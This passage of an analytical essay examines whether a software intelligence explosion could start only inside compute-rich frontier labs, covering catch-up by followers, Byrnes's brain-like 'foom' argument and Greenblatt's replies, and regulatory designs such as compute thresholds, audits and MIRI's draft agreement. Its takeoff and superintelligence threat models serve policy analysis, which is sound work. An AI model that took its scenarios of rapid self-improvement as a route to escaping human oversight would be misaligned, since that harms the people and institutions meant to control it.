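DeepSeek succeeded partly by copying, but it had also developed efficient methods of its own, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Working with little compute may have encouraged this, since a lab planning an enormous training run loses more if a risky idea fails. Still, OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile.

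R1 also helped actors with far fewer resources than DeepSeek. Developers used its answers to train versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for R1. Abilities can therefore spread to models that run on cheap hardware, but the smallest models are much less capable than R1.

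DeepSeek got close to the frontier in about four months with a tenth of the training compute, so a tenfold shortage does not by itself prevent an outsider from having a strong model. But DeepSeek still had a large research staff and thousands of chips, and it was following a leader. Its success is little evidence that it could have kept improving at the same speed with nobody ahead of it.

### How quickly the required compute falls

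Other actors can also wait for the training compute needed for a given level of ability to fall. Ho and others found that it fell by a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023, counting only the main training run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and also counts training after the main run. For each level on a general index of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

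The slopes of the lines vary widely, with a median fall of 16-fold per year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The interval is wide partly because few models define each line, and newer models may have been trained more on tasks like those in the tests.

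Suppose an outsider has a fixed amount of training compute and wants to match today's best model. The wait depends on the yearly fall:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | With 10% of the lab's training compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is a recent example of fast catch-up. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, over eleven times as much.

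We can't use these rates in the feedback equation as an outsider's own research speed, because they measure how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, often with the help of its answers. An outsider that caught up would no longer have a stronger model to learn from, so its progress would then depend only on its own research.

### A fixed lag behind a faster lab

A four-month lag leaves a follower further behind if the leading lab speeds up. Suppose the lab starts to make ten months of progress, measured at its old pace, in each calendar month. A follower that reproduces everything four months later is then 40 months of old-pace progress behind. If the lab also keeps each model internal for four months before the follower can start copying it, the gap is 80 months.

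A follower that copies the lab's work at a constant four-month delay gets the same acceleration as the lab, four months later. When the lab jumps to ten times its old pace, the follower spends the next four months copying work from before the jump, so the gap grows from 4 months of progress at the old pace to 40. After that, the follower also moves ten times as fast, and the gap stops growing.

It is different if the follower can't keep up with the new pace. Let v be the lab's pace and f the follower's. Once the lab has settled at its new pace, the lag grows by 1 − f/v months in every calendar month. Starting from a four-month lag behind a lab moving at ten times the old pace, the follower's position a year later is:

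| Follower's pace (old pace = 1) | Lag after a year | Distance behind in old-pace months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 40 |
| 9 | 5.2 months | 52 |
| 5 | 10 months | 100 |
| 1 | 14.8 months | 148 |

Which row applies depends on where the lab's progress comes from. A better training recipe can spread in full through a paper or a new employee, but if the progress comes from a larger supply of chips, a follower that copies every idea without matching the chips gradually falls behind. The follower also gradually falls behind if the lab withholds its models for longer as they get better, or if the lab's researchers have much stronger AI help than the follower's do.

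AI can also shorten the delay, because automated researchers could work out from a few hints how a rival's model was made. Training is harder to speed up. Epoch AI notes that a company that instantly understood every idea in a new model would still need about three months to train its own. If progress is ten times faster than before, that alone puts the company behind by 30 months of progress at the old pace. To keep the gap to four months at the old pace, it would have to copy everything within 12 days.

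Even in the third row, the follower moves five times faster than the lab did before. The claim that an explosion would happen only inside compute-rich frontier labs holds only if followers stay near the bottom of the table. The present lag doesn't show whether they would, because it reflects a period when labs sold access to most of their best models within months.

### Whether improvement comes from many actors

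Some people, including the economist Robin Hanson, think it is a mistake to look for a single place where an explosion starts. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that progress mostly consists of many small improvements, which people throughout an economy find and then trade or copy. He thought a single project could not soon outgrow the rest of the world by improving itself, because it uses far more improvements than it makes. Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than all the rest, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would not need to trade for them.

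James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas make a newer version of the case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They see intelligence as social, and expect the next explosion to look more like a growing city of people and AI agents than a single enormous mind. In their view, new abilities come from many different agents specialising, arguing and checking each other's work.

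The distribution of chips partly supports the view that others could follow. If five labs used about 6 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, everyone else had nearly 10 million, almost six times as many as OpenAI. Those chips mostly do other work, and their users don't coordinate. But many separate groups that test small changes and publish their findings could together run more small experiments than any single lab.

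The evidence on how much small improvements matter is mixed. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two big changes account for 88% of a decade's efficiency gains, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might instead come from better data. That would make Hanson's view more plausible, because good data on law, medicine or engineering depends on knowledge that no AI lab has by itself.

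One reply to Evans and his co-authors is that a lab can build a society of agents inside its own data centres, using stronger agents than the public has. The lab's agents can read everything that outsiders publish, while outsiders see little of what the lab's agents find. So even if improvements come from all over the world, the acceleration can still be fastest inside one company.

Hanson's argument works better as an objection to the claim that one company will pull far ahead of everyone else than as a prediction of where AI research will speed up first. It also depends on the labs continuing to trade with the rest of the economy. They did so in 2026, selling their models to hundreds of millions of people, but several of Field's interviewees expected that to change.

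### States and new companies

A government could assemble chips, staff and models that no start-up could afford. At the rents used above, 100,000 H100 equivalents would cost $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion a year, well within the budget of many countries. That is about 6% of the number OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A state can also order companies on its territory to cooperate or, like China in *AI 2027*, steal a model's weights. In seven of Field's interviews, the researchers expected governments to step in if a lab tried to keep a system that could automate AI research to itself.

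China is the most serious candidate outside the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, though these companies can smuggle some and rent others abroad. Epoch AI thinks the difference in compute is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later years, when China may make more good chips of its own. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the real gap may be widening.

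An intelligence explosion in China might also come late for reasons besides compute. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that companies there care mostly about applications and making money, and that people in China tend to think an intelligence explosion is impossible or many years away. This is one person's impression, and these attitudes could change quickly if an American lab visibly pulled ahead.

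Investors have begun to fund companies founded to build self-improving AI. Ricursive Intelligence raised $300 million in January 2026 to automate chip design, which would drive the slower hardware loop. Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to have AI improve AI research, has reportedly raised at least $500 million. Former researchers from the large labs helped found both companies, so both start with some of the labs' knowledge.

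If Recursive Superintelligence spent $500 million solely on renting chips, it could get between 15,000 and 29,000 H100 equivalents for a year, or 0.8% to 1.7% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. A well-funded start-up could therefore have roughly the 1% of a lab's chips assumed so far for a hypothetical outsider, for about a year before the money ran out. It would start with an open model some months old and have no customers competing for its chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than half of that $500 million on research compute in a year.

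## Whether a new kind of AI could take off on little compute

DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax build the same kind of AI as the frontier labs, so they need the same resources in smaller amounts. A team that found a far more efficient way for machines to learn might hardly need those resources. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that somebody will eventually find one. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.) He thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence, however much compute and effort companies add. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance assume otherwise.

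Ten or twenty years ago, Yudkowsky and others often imagined a small team whose AI improved itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or months on very little hardware, a "brain in a box in a basement". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks what returns an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent, which is an early version of the question about r. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as arguing that because human brains are inefficient, and human institutions even more so, AI would be much better than people at AI research and would improve itself quickly.

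Byrnes expects a similar result but gives self-improvement a minor role. He thinks the step that matters is reaching a general ability to work things out, which an AI that can do excellent research already has.

### Byrnes's three premises

Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a much more efficient method exists. He sees the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and computers, which have little to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes guesses that an AI that learned in a similar way would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run.

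The next premise is that this algorithm has a fairly simple core which nobody has found. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. A complete theory would let programmers simulate a cortex able to talk, reason and run a company, but existing simulations fall far short of this. In Byrnes's view, language models lack the core because they get most of their power from imitating human text. Imitation quickly takes them to what people already know, but it is unclear how they get much further. He contrasts them with children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

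Finally, Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will be very close. He guesses that getting there will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, at most two years' work for 15 people, compared with the millions of person-years that *AI 2027* implies. In calendar time, he guesses zero to two years, where zero means that a single training run goes all the way to superintelligence.

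He compares the new method to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes little extra work. A brain-like AI could have more neurons than a person, think faster, and make copies of itself that share what they learn. Researchers who got stuck could look for the missing details in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

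Byrnes explains the difference from *AI 2027* with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but an enormous automated workforce makes optimisation power rise faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once the new kind of AI is discovered, so a few people would supply enough optimisation power for a takeoff.

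We can't use the estimates of r to judge whether he is right, because they come from existing methods. Ord adds that the standard models often describe only an "efficiency explosion", with more workers but not smarter ones.

The jump Byrnes describes would give a small team an AI researcher better than anything in the labs, and that AI could then start a software intelligence explosion. The jump itself would not be one, since people could do all the research behind it.

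### The brain measured in chips

The standard estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to estimates of how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second is enough, and finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

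An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, so on Carlsmith's central estimate one chip could do the work of one brain. The next table shows how many brain equivalents different numbers of chips could run at human speed:

| Hardware | If a brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ten H100s | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
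| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 170 million | 1.7 million | 17,000 |

Carlsmith estimates a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. If it took 10²¹, one brain equivalent would need a million H100s, and OpenAI could have run fewer than two brain equivalents.

These comparisons assume that the chip's memory is large and fast enough, though Carlsmith says memory is often the real limit. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain moves about one byte of data for every operation, while graphics chips can move only a hundredth or a thousandth as much. If an AI needed to move as much data per operation as the brain does, one brain equivalent could take 100 to 1,000 chips instead of one, which a start-up could obtain but someone working in a basement could not.

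Training matters more than running for Byrnes's argument. He guesses that the new method would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Another way to get a figure is to multiply the brain's computation by the 20 years it takes a person to grow up. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* predicts that human-level AI will need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4. At the rents used earlier, about $2 to $4 an hour for each H100, these assumptions give:

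| Basis for the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on ten H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4 (Byrnes) | 2 × 10²² | 3 weeks | 6 hours | $11,000 to $22,000 |
| 20 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²³ | 2 years | 1 week | $340,000 to $680,000 |
| Same as GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 63 years | 8 months | $11 million to $22 million |
| 20 years at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²⁵ | 200 years | 2 years | $34 million to $68 million |

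(The times assume that the chips run at full speed and can share the work perfectly.)

Byrnes's figure is optimistic. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But a well-funded start-up could afford even the last row. If an algorithm as efficient as the brain's became public, developers outside the frontier labs could get enough compute to train with it.

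The table leaves out the resources needed to find the algorithm. Carlsmith stresses that enough hardware is no help without the right software, which may be very hard to create.

### Discoveries on a few chips

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the search for a new kind of AI doesn't have to take a frontier lab's compute. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he cited four past advances as examples. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments in the transformer paper each used at most 64 chips from 2017, which he equated with about two of today's. He also mentioned ResNet, a later image network, and the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1, but gave no numbers for either.

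Patel objected that the transformer became important only because other people tested it at ever larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Training GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the original transformer paper. Sutskever's examples are evidence about discovering ideas rather than using them at scale. He accepts that more compute helps to build the very best system.

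Byrnes's argument depends on a method that needs little compute at every stage, from the first test to superintelligence. None of Sutskever's examples met that condition, so the brain remains the only evidence that such a method is possible.

Patel also asked how SSI could tell which of 50 promising ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that a company doing something really different doesn't need the largest possible test to prove it. He added that the big labs spend much of their money on serving customers and divide their research among many projects. But by the public estimates Patel cited, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Even so, $3 billion would pay a year's rent on 5% to 10% as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. SSI's success would therefore be weak evidence of what 15 people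 with ten chips could do.

### Why nobody has found it yet

If such a method exists and would be worth a fortune, it's odd that nobody has found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they first became possible. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. These are weak comparisons, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, his other example, is a closer comparison. This famous problem in mathematics has carried a million-dollar prize for years, and its eventual proof might still turn out to be short.

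A better explanation is that few people are looking for a new kind of AI. Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". Companies like scaling because adding data and compute reliably improves a model, whereas research may produce nothing. They all began to do the same thing, and he thinks there are now more AI companies than ideas. Labs that have committed billions to language models could easily overlook a method that does nothing impressive at small scale.

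Good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a while. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. But two years is short compared with the decades neuroscientists have spent studying the cortex.

Recent progress also counts against Byrnes's claim that language models will stall. According to Patel, an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours in 2026, so such systems can learn to do more than imitate human text. Byrnes sets a different test, which is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Patel also quotes Ord as finding very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Language models may still stall before they can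 do these things, but the limit is further away than it looked in 2025.

### What evolution's search cost

A child's 20 years of learning build on a very long evolutionary search, which an estimate of the compute used in one lifetime leaves out. If researchers had to repeat that search by computer, they might need far more compute than anyone has.

Byrnes answers that evolution passed on a compact design, which researchers can study directly instead of searching for it again. Sutskever thinks evolution helped us a lot with seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He takes this as a sign that people simply have a better learning method. He also cautions that neurons may do more computation than we think.

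This is a reasonable argument that a better method exists, but it doesn't show that anybody can find it soon. Researchers have been able to study brains all along and haven't found it. A search that needs a lot of compute would support the "only there" claim only if the labs had enough compute to finish it and others didn't.

### Whether a lab would get there first

The labs may soon have millions of automated researchers looking for better methods. Patel thinks AI research suits them because it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. If the missing method is an unnoticed combination of known ideas, as the transformer partly was, the labs could well find it before any small team does.

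Byrnes doubts that language models will ever be more than useful research tools, like a search engine or a good programming library. If he is wrong, outsiders searching for a new kind of AI would have to use fewer copies and older versions of these models than the labs.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a more damaging objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that early versions of a new method will be inefficient, so they will be useful first to whoever has the most chips. He expects someone with a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

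He gives the example of an early version that matches the best human experts only after using 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in four days. An actor with 1% of that compute would take 14 months, and one with 1,000 H100s would take 20 years. The labs' chips are therefore a large advantage if the method becomes efficient gradually.

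The two also disagree about AlphaZero. Greenblatt estimates from its results that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute. A team that reached the first level with ten H100s would then need 300 to 3,000 to reach the second in the same time, which is still cheap. But he expects lower returns for AI in general. At the point where AI matches the best people, he estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. If that rate held over the whole range, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times more compute, or 400,000 H100s, which hardly anyone outside the leading labs has.

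Byrnes replies to this kind of argument that he can't think of anything that would make the takeoff gradual. The new method would have to do impressive work and yet remain short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. Greenblatt answers that closing a 1,000-fold gap in efficiency is slow work. He points out that the basic recipe for language models would fit in 30 pages but still took years to develop.

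The history of AI gives Greenblatt some support. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a new paradigm as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. But it attributes most past gains in efficiency to many small changes that add up, which is closer to the view Hanson defended against Yudkowsky. Gundlach and colleagues instead credited most of a decade's gains to two big changes, so the record is disputed. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long series of small improvements comes from language models' reliance on data and compute, and wouldn't occur with a brain-like method.

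Even if a new kind of AI needs a lab's compute at first, it may not for long. Renting enough chips for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $340 million to $680 million. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms together make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. If training such a system got cheaper at that rate, the same run would cost less than $1 million after five years. By then, though, the labs might have used their lead to start their own intelligence explosion.

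A small team developing a new method would stay ahead only if it kept the decisive step secret, or if so little work remained that nobody had time to copy it. Byrnes thinks the researchers closest to such a method experiment with toy models and publish their results. A lab could read their papers and rerun their experiments at a far larger scale within days.

### How far the case damages each claim

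If all of Byrnes's premises hold, a software intelligence explosion would not be confined to compute-rich frontier labs. He expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known. They would not need to rent a lab's worth of chips or wait for an open model. They also would not need millions of automated researchers to start an explosion, since each automated researcher could be better than any human.

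If the early version needs a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, a software intelligence explosion could happen only inside compute-rich frontier labs until smaller clusters are enough. That limit would be temporary, lasting perhaps a few years.

A new kind of AI would weaken the "first there" claim less. Labs would lose most of their compute advantage, but they would still have skilled researchers, the best AI assistants and the chance to copy published work. They may also reach an explosion without the new method. Byrnes expects the method to arrive between 2030 and 2050, while Patel expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. If Patel is right, a lab's explosion could be over before any small team finds a new method, and the lab's AI would probably invent that method itself.

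We can learn almost nothing from the lack of a new method in 2026, because Byrnes didn't expect one before 2030. He also thinks such a method would look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence, so clear evidence might come very late.

A takeoff on little compute would become much more likely if a small system, trained from scratch on a few dozen chips and without imitating human text, learned to do intellectual work that the best language models can't. A theory of the cortex that worked as a computer program would be even stronger evidence. It would be weaker evidence if language models kept failing for years at long, open-ended projects despite much more compute.

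A takeoff on little compute would look less likely if language models passed tests such as building a company on their own. It would also look less likely if a promising new method first became useful on a very large cluster and could run on little compute only years later. The same is true if millions of automated researchers, free to depart from current methods, searched for a long time and found only modest gains in efficiency.

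## What follows for rules aimed at large developers

Rules for a few large companies would miss a software intelligence explosion that began on a few dozen chips elsewhere. If one can start only inside compute-rich labs, a government can regulate a handful of companies and the data centres they use, and leave everybody else alone. If one would merely start there first, the same rules would be enough only until others catch up.

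In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give rough figures for how long other developers would take to catch up. If the United States halted AI development on its own, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years.

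Followers may take longer to catch up than their present lag suggests, because a leader that slows down gives them less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. It concludes that limits on American labs' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That makes rules for the leaders look more useful, but only until followers' own automated researchers are making fast progress, since followers would then no longer need to copy anyone.

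### The compute thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The thresholds cover the compute used to train a particular model, which in California includes later fine-tuning. They exclude test runs that contribute nothing to the model and the compute used to run the finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own research.

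Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss compute thresholds often consider only the final training run, although developing a model takes much more compute.

This hardly affects whether the law applies to a leading lab, since its largest models are over the threshold anyway. It matters more for outsiders, because a company that ran 20,000 copies of somebody else's open-weight model to do research would use no training compute until it began to train or modify a model.

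Even for the leading labs, the laws require little information about automated research. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside a company or don't specify which figures the company must report.

### Reporting and audits for the leading developers

Chan and colleagues would close that gap by having companies report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. These could include the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, the pace of efficiency gains, and incidents involving internal AI systems. Governments could also require outside evaluators to test a system before the company uses it internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

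The strongest requirements would fall on companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level of that ability. This would usefully cover small companies with an unusually good automated researcher, which a compute threshold could miss.

This design relies on the "first there" claim but not the "only there" claim, because its purpose is to give warning, and a warning from the first labs to accelerate is useful even if others follow. If the acceleration started somewhere else, though, the labs' reports would show nothing unusual, and officials could take that as reassurance. The ability threshold helps only if somebody measures the small company's AI. A team working on a new kind of AI might not know how capable it was until very late, and the government might not know that the team existed.

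The leading labs have begun to publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to check such figures.

Announcements of restraint are worth less without independent checks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's statement of 30 November 2026 that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so outsiders could not confirm the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one, and asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to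 90 days.

A mandatory wait would go further than a reporting rule, and the faster a lab was moving, the more progress it would give up. A follower that the law didn't cover could use the time to catch up.

### Limits on experiment compute

Another option is to limit the chips that labs use for research. In Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic, extra experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, and he says the analysis favours rules of this kind. In the formula he uses, a rule that kept experiment compute fixed would roughly halve the speed-up a lab gets from researchers who are four times as productive.

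In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a government or an auditor could check such a limit. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify it as research on AI capabilities or something else, and publish the totals. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%.

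In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, a 3.3-fold cut. Suppose that experiments shrink by the same factor while the amount of research labour stays the same. With equal weights on labour and compute, the production function gives:

| Elasticity σ | Pace right after the cut | Labour needed to regain the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | no amount is enough |
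| 1 | 55% | 3.3 times as much |
| 2 | 60% | 2.1 times as much |

The immediate slowdown is similar in all three rows, but it lasts only if labour can't replace experiments. Anthropic's employees reported that their productivity gain from AI had doubled within a few months. If a lab's research labour kept doubling like that, the lab would regain its old pace after about one doubling if σ is 2, and after fewer than two if σ is 1. The reports are weak evidence, and the slowdown would probably last longer if the limit also covered the chips running automated researchers. Still, regulators might have to keep tightening the limit to hold progress at the same speed.

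So this design relies on premise 1 of the lab argument in its strong form, that research requires large amounts of experiment compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent events rule out the most extreme versions of that premise. He writes that more labour had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research without compute becoming a bottleneck, though he still finds it plausible that compute will become one later. His argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic was adding experiment compute throughout, because the doubling then doesn't show what happens when compute is fixed.

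A limit on experiment compute is most useful when σ is close to 1, where experiments hold research back a good deal but not enough to stop it from accelerating. The limit slows research more when σ is low, but then the lab couldn't accelerate much anyway, so there would be little explosion to prevent.

The limit's effect also depends on who has the other chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute was outside the five leading labs at the end of 2025, so a rule for those five would not have applied to most of it, though it would cover more if their share grew. And if a lab moved chips from research to serving customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example, outsiders might find it easier to rent that lab's models for their own research.

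### How a fixed threshold erodes

A compute threshold becomes less effective over time even if nobody breaks the law. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and developers then learn to train an equally capable one with three times less compute each year, or six times less:

| Years from now | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
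| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years, the model needs 27 times less compute at the slower rate and 216 times less at the faster one. A developer could train it without reaching California's threshold or even the European one. The slower rate is the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. In a post explaining its proposed limits, MIRI says recent progress appears to be much faster.

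This erosion defeats a rule meant to keep a particular ability under supervision, such as help with designing a biological weapon, because more and more people can train a model with that ability outside the rule. But it doesn't show that any of them could start an intelligence explosion. They can reproduce a three-year-old model, but the labs will have better ones by then. The yearly fall in required compute also applies only to the main training run, so they would still need the chips to run thousands of automated researchers and test their ideas. And since some of the past efficiency gains depended on scale, a developer with little compute may not get the full 27-fold saving.

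The conclusion would change if the old model could already do all the work of AI researchers and an explosion took a fixed amount of compute. The part of that compute used for training would then eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

### Limits on small clusters and published research

MIRI's draft agreement assumes that the required compute will keep falling unless somebody stops the research that lowers it. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of existing models could use at most 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that the ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in current EU law and a hundredth of the one in California's.

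A hidden cluster within the size limit of 16 H100s could hardly complete a banned run, because it would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even at full speed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the limits should leave out most household and personal use, since an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers.

If research continued and training got three times more efficient every year, the cluster limit would have to shrink just as fast. It would fall to 0.6 of an H100 after three years and to a single home computer after about four. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, as well as research that would undermine the monitoring. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list.

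They also worry about sudden advances. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone made training 7.2 times more efficient, which is about two years of normal progress at once. A completely different kind of AI might need so little compute that their limits would not stop it.

Limits on compute would not prevent much of this research. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study would have been possible on eight H100s, which is half the number the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. The experiments behind the transformer used about 1/250 of the computation at which monitoring would begin.

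This third design relies on the "only there" claim being false, or becoming false within the decades the agreement might have to last. If the claim is true, the agreement could still prevent an explosion, but most of its restrictions on small actors would be unnecessary. The agreement could fail if a new method needed less than 10²² FLOP, because nobody would have to ask for approval, or if it took effect after someone had published a model that could automate AI research. The draft mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues say controlling what people do with existing models would take more invasive measures.

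### Objections to the wider rules

The draft would severely restrict open and academic research. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took four to five times as much training compute as the draft allows, so nobody could train another model of that size. Universities could keep working on narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but not on better general methods, the subject of much academic research in machine learning. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that the ban may have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research. But they argue that any ban on large training runs will fail if algorithms keep improving, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the restrictions.

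Someone who rejects that estimate of the danger has little reason to accept the ban. For those who share it, the argument depends on how likely a small actor is to succeed, and there is little evidence on that.

Much milder rules have met a similar objection. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece, reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in American law. Sacks said this would cover many smaller companies, and that a start-up that fine-tuned an open model of that size would presumably have all the same duties. OhmyNews puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷ FLOP and argues that a threshold at that level would be enough.

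It would be enough for a rule about whichever models are largest, but a threshold at the frontier goes out of date sooner if the rule is about what models can do. At the slower rate in the example, in a little over two years it would take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model as good as today's best. The problem for start-ups is easier to fix. MIRI's draft counts further training separately from the original run, so a company that made small changes to an existing model could stay well below the limit.

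Wide rules also give governments more power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest sharing control between countries and defining the authorities' powers narrowly.

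Enforcement may be the hardest problem. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. One reader of MIRI's explanation thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, and a single H100 could do that much computation in a little over a day. The reader argues that no plan should depend on a limit that low because nobody could enforce it.

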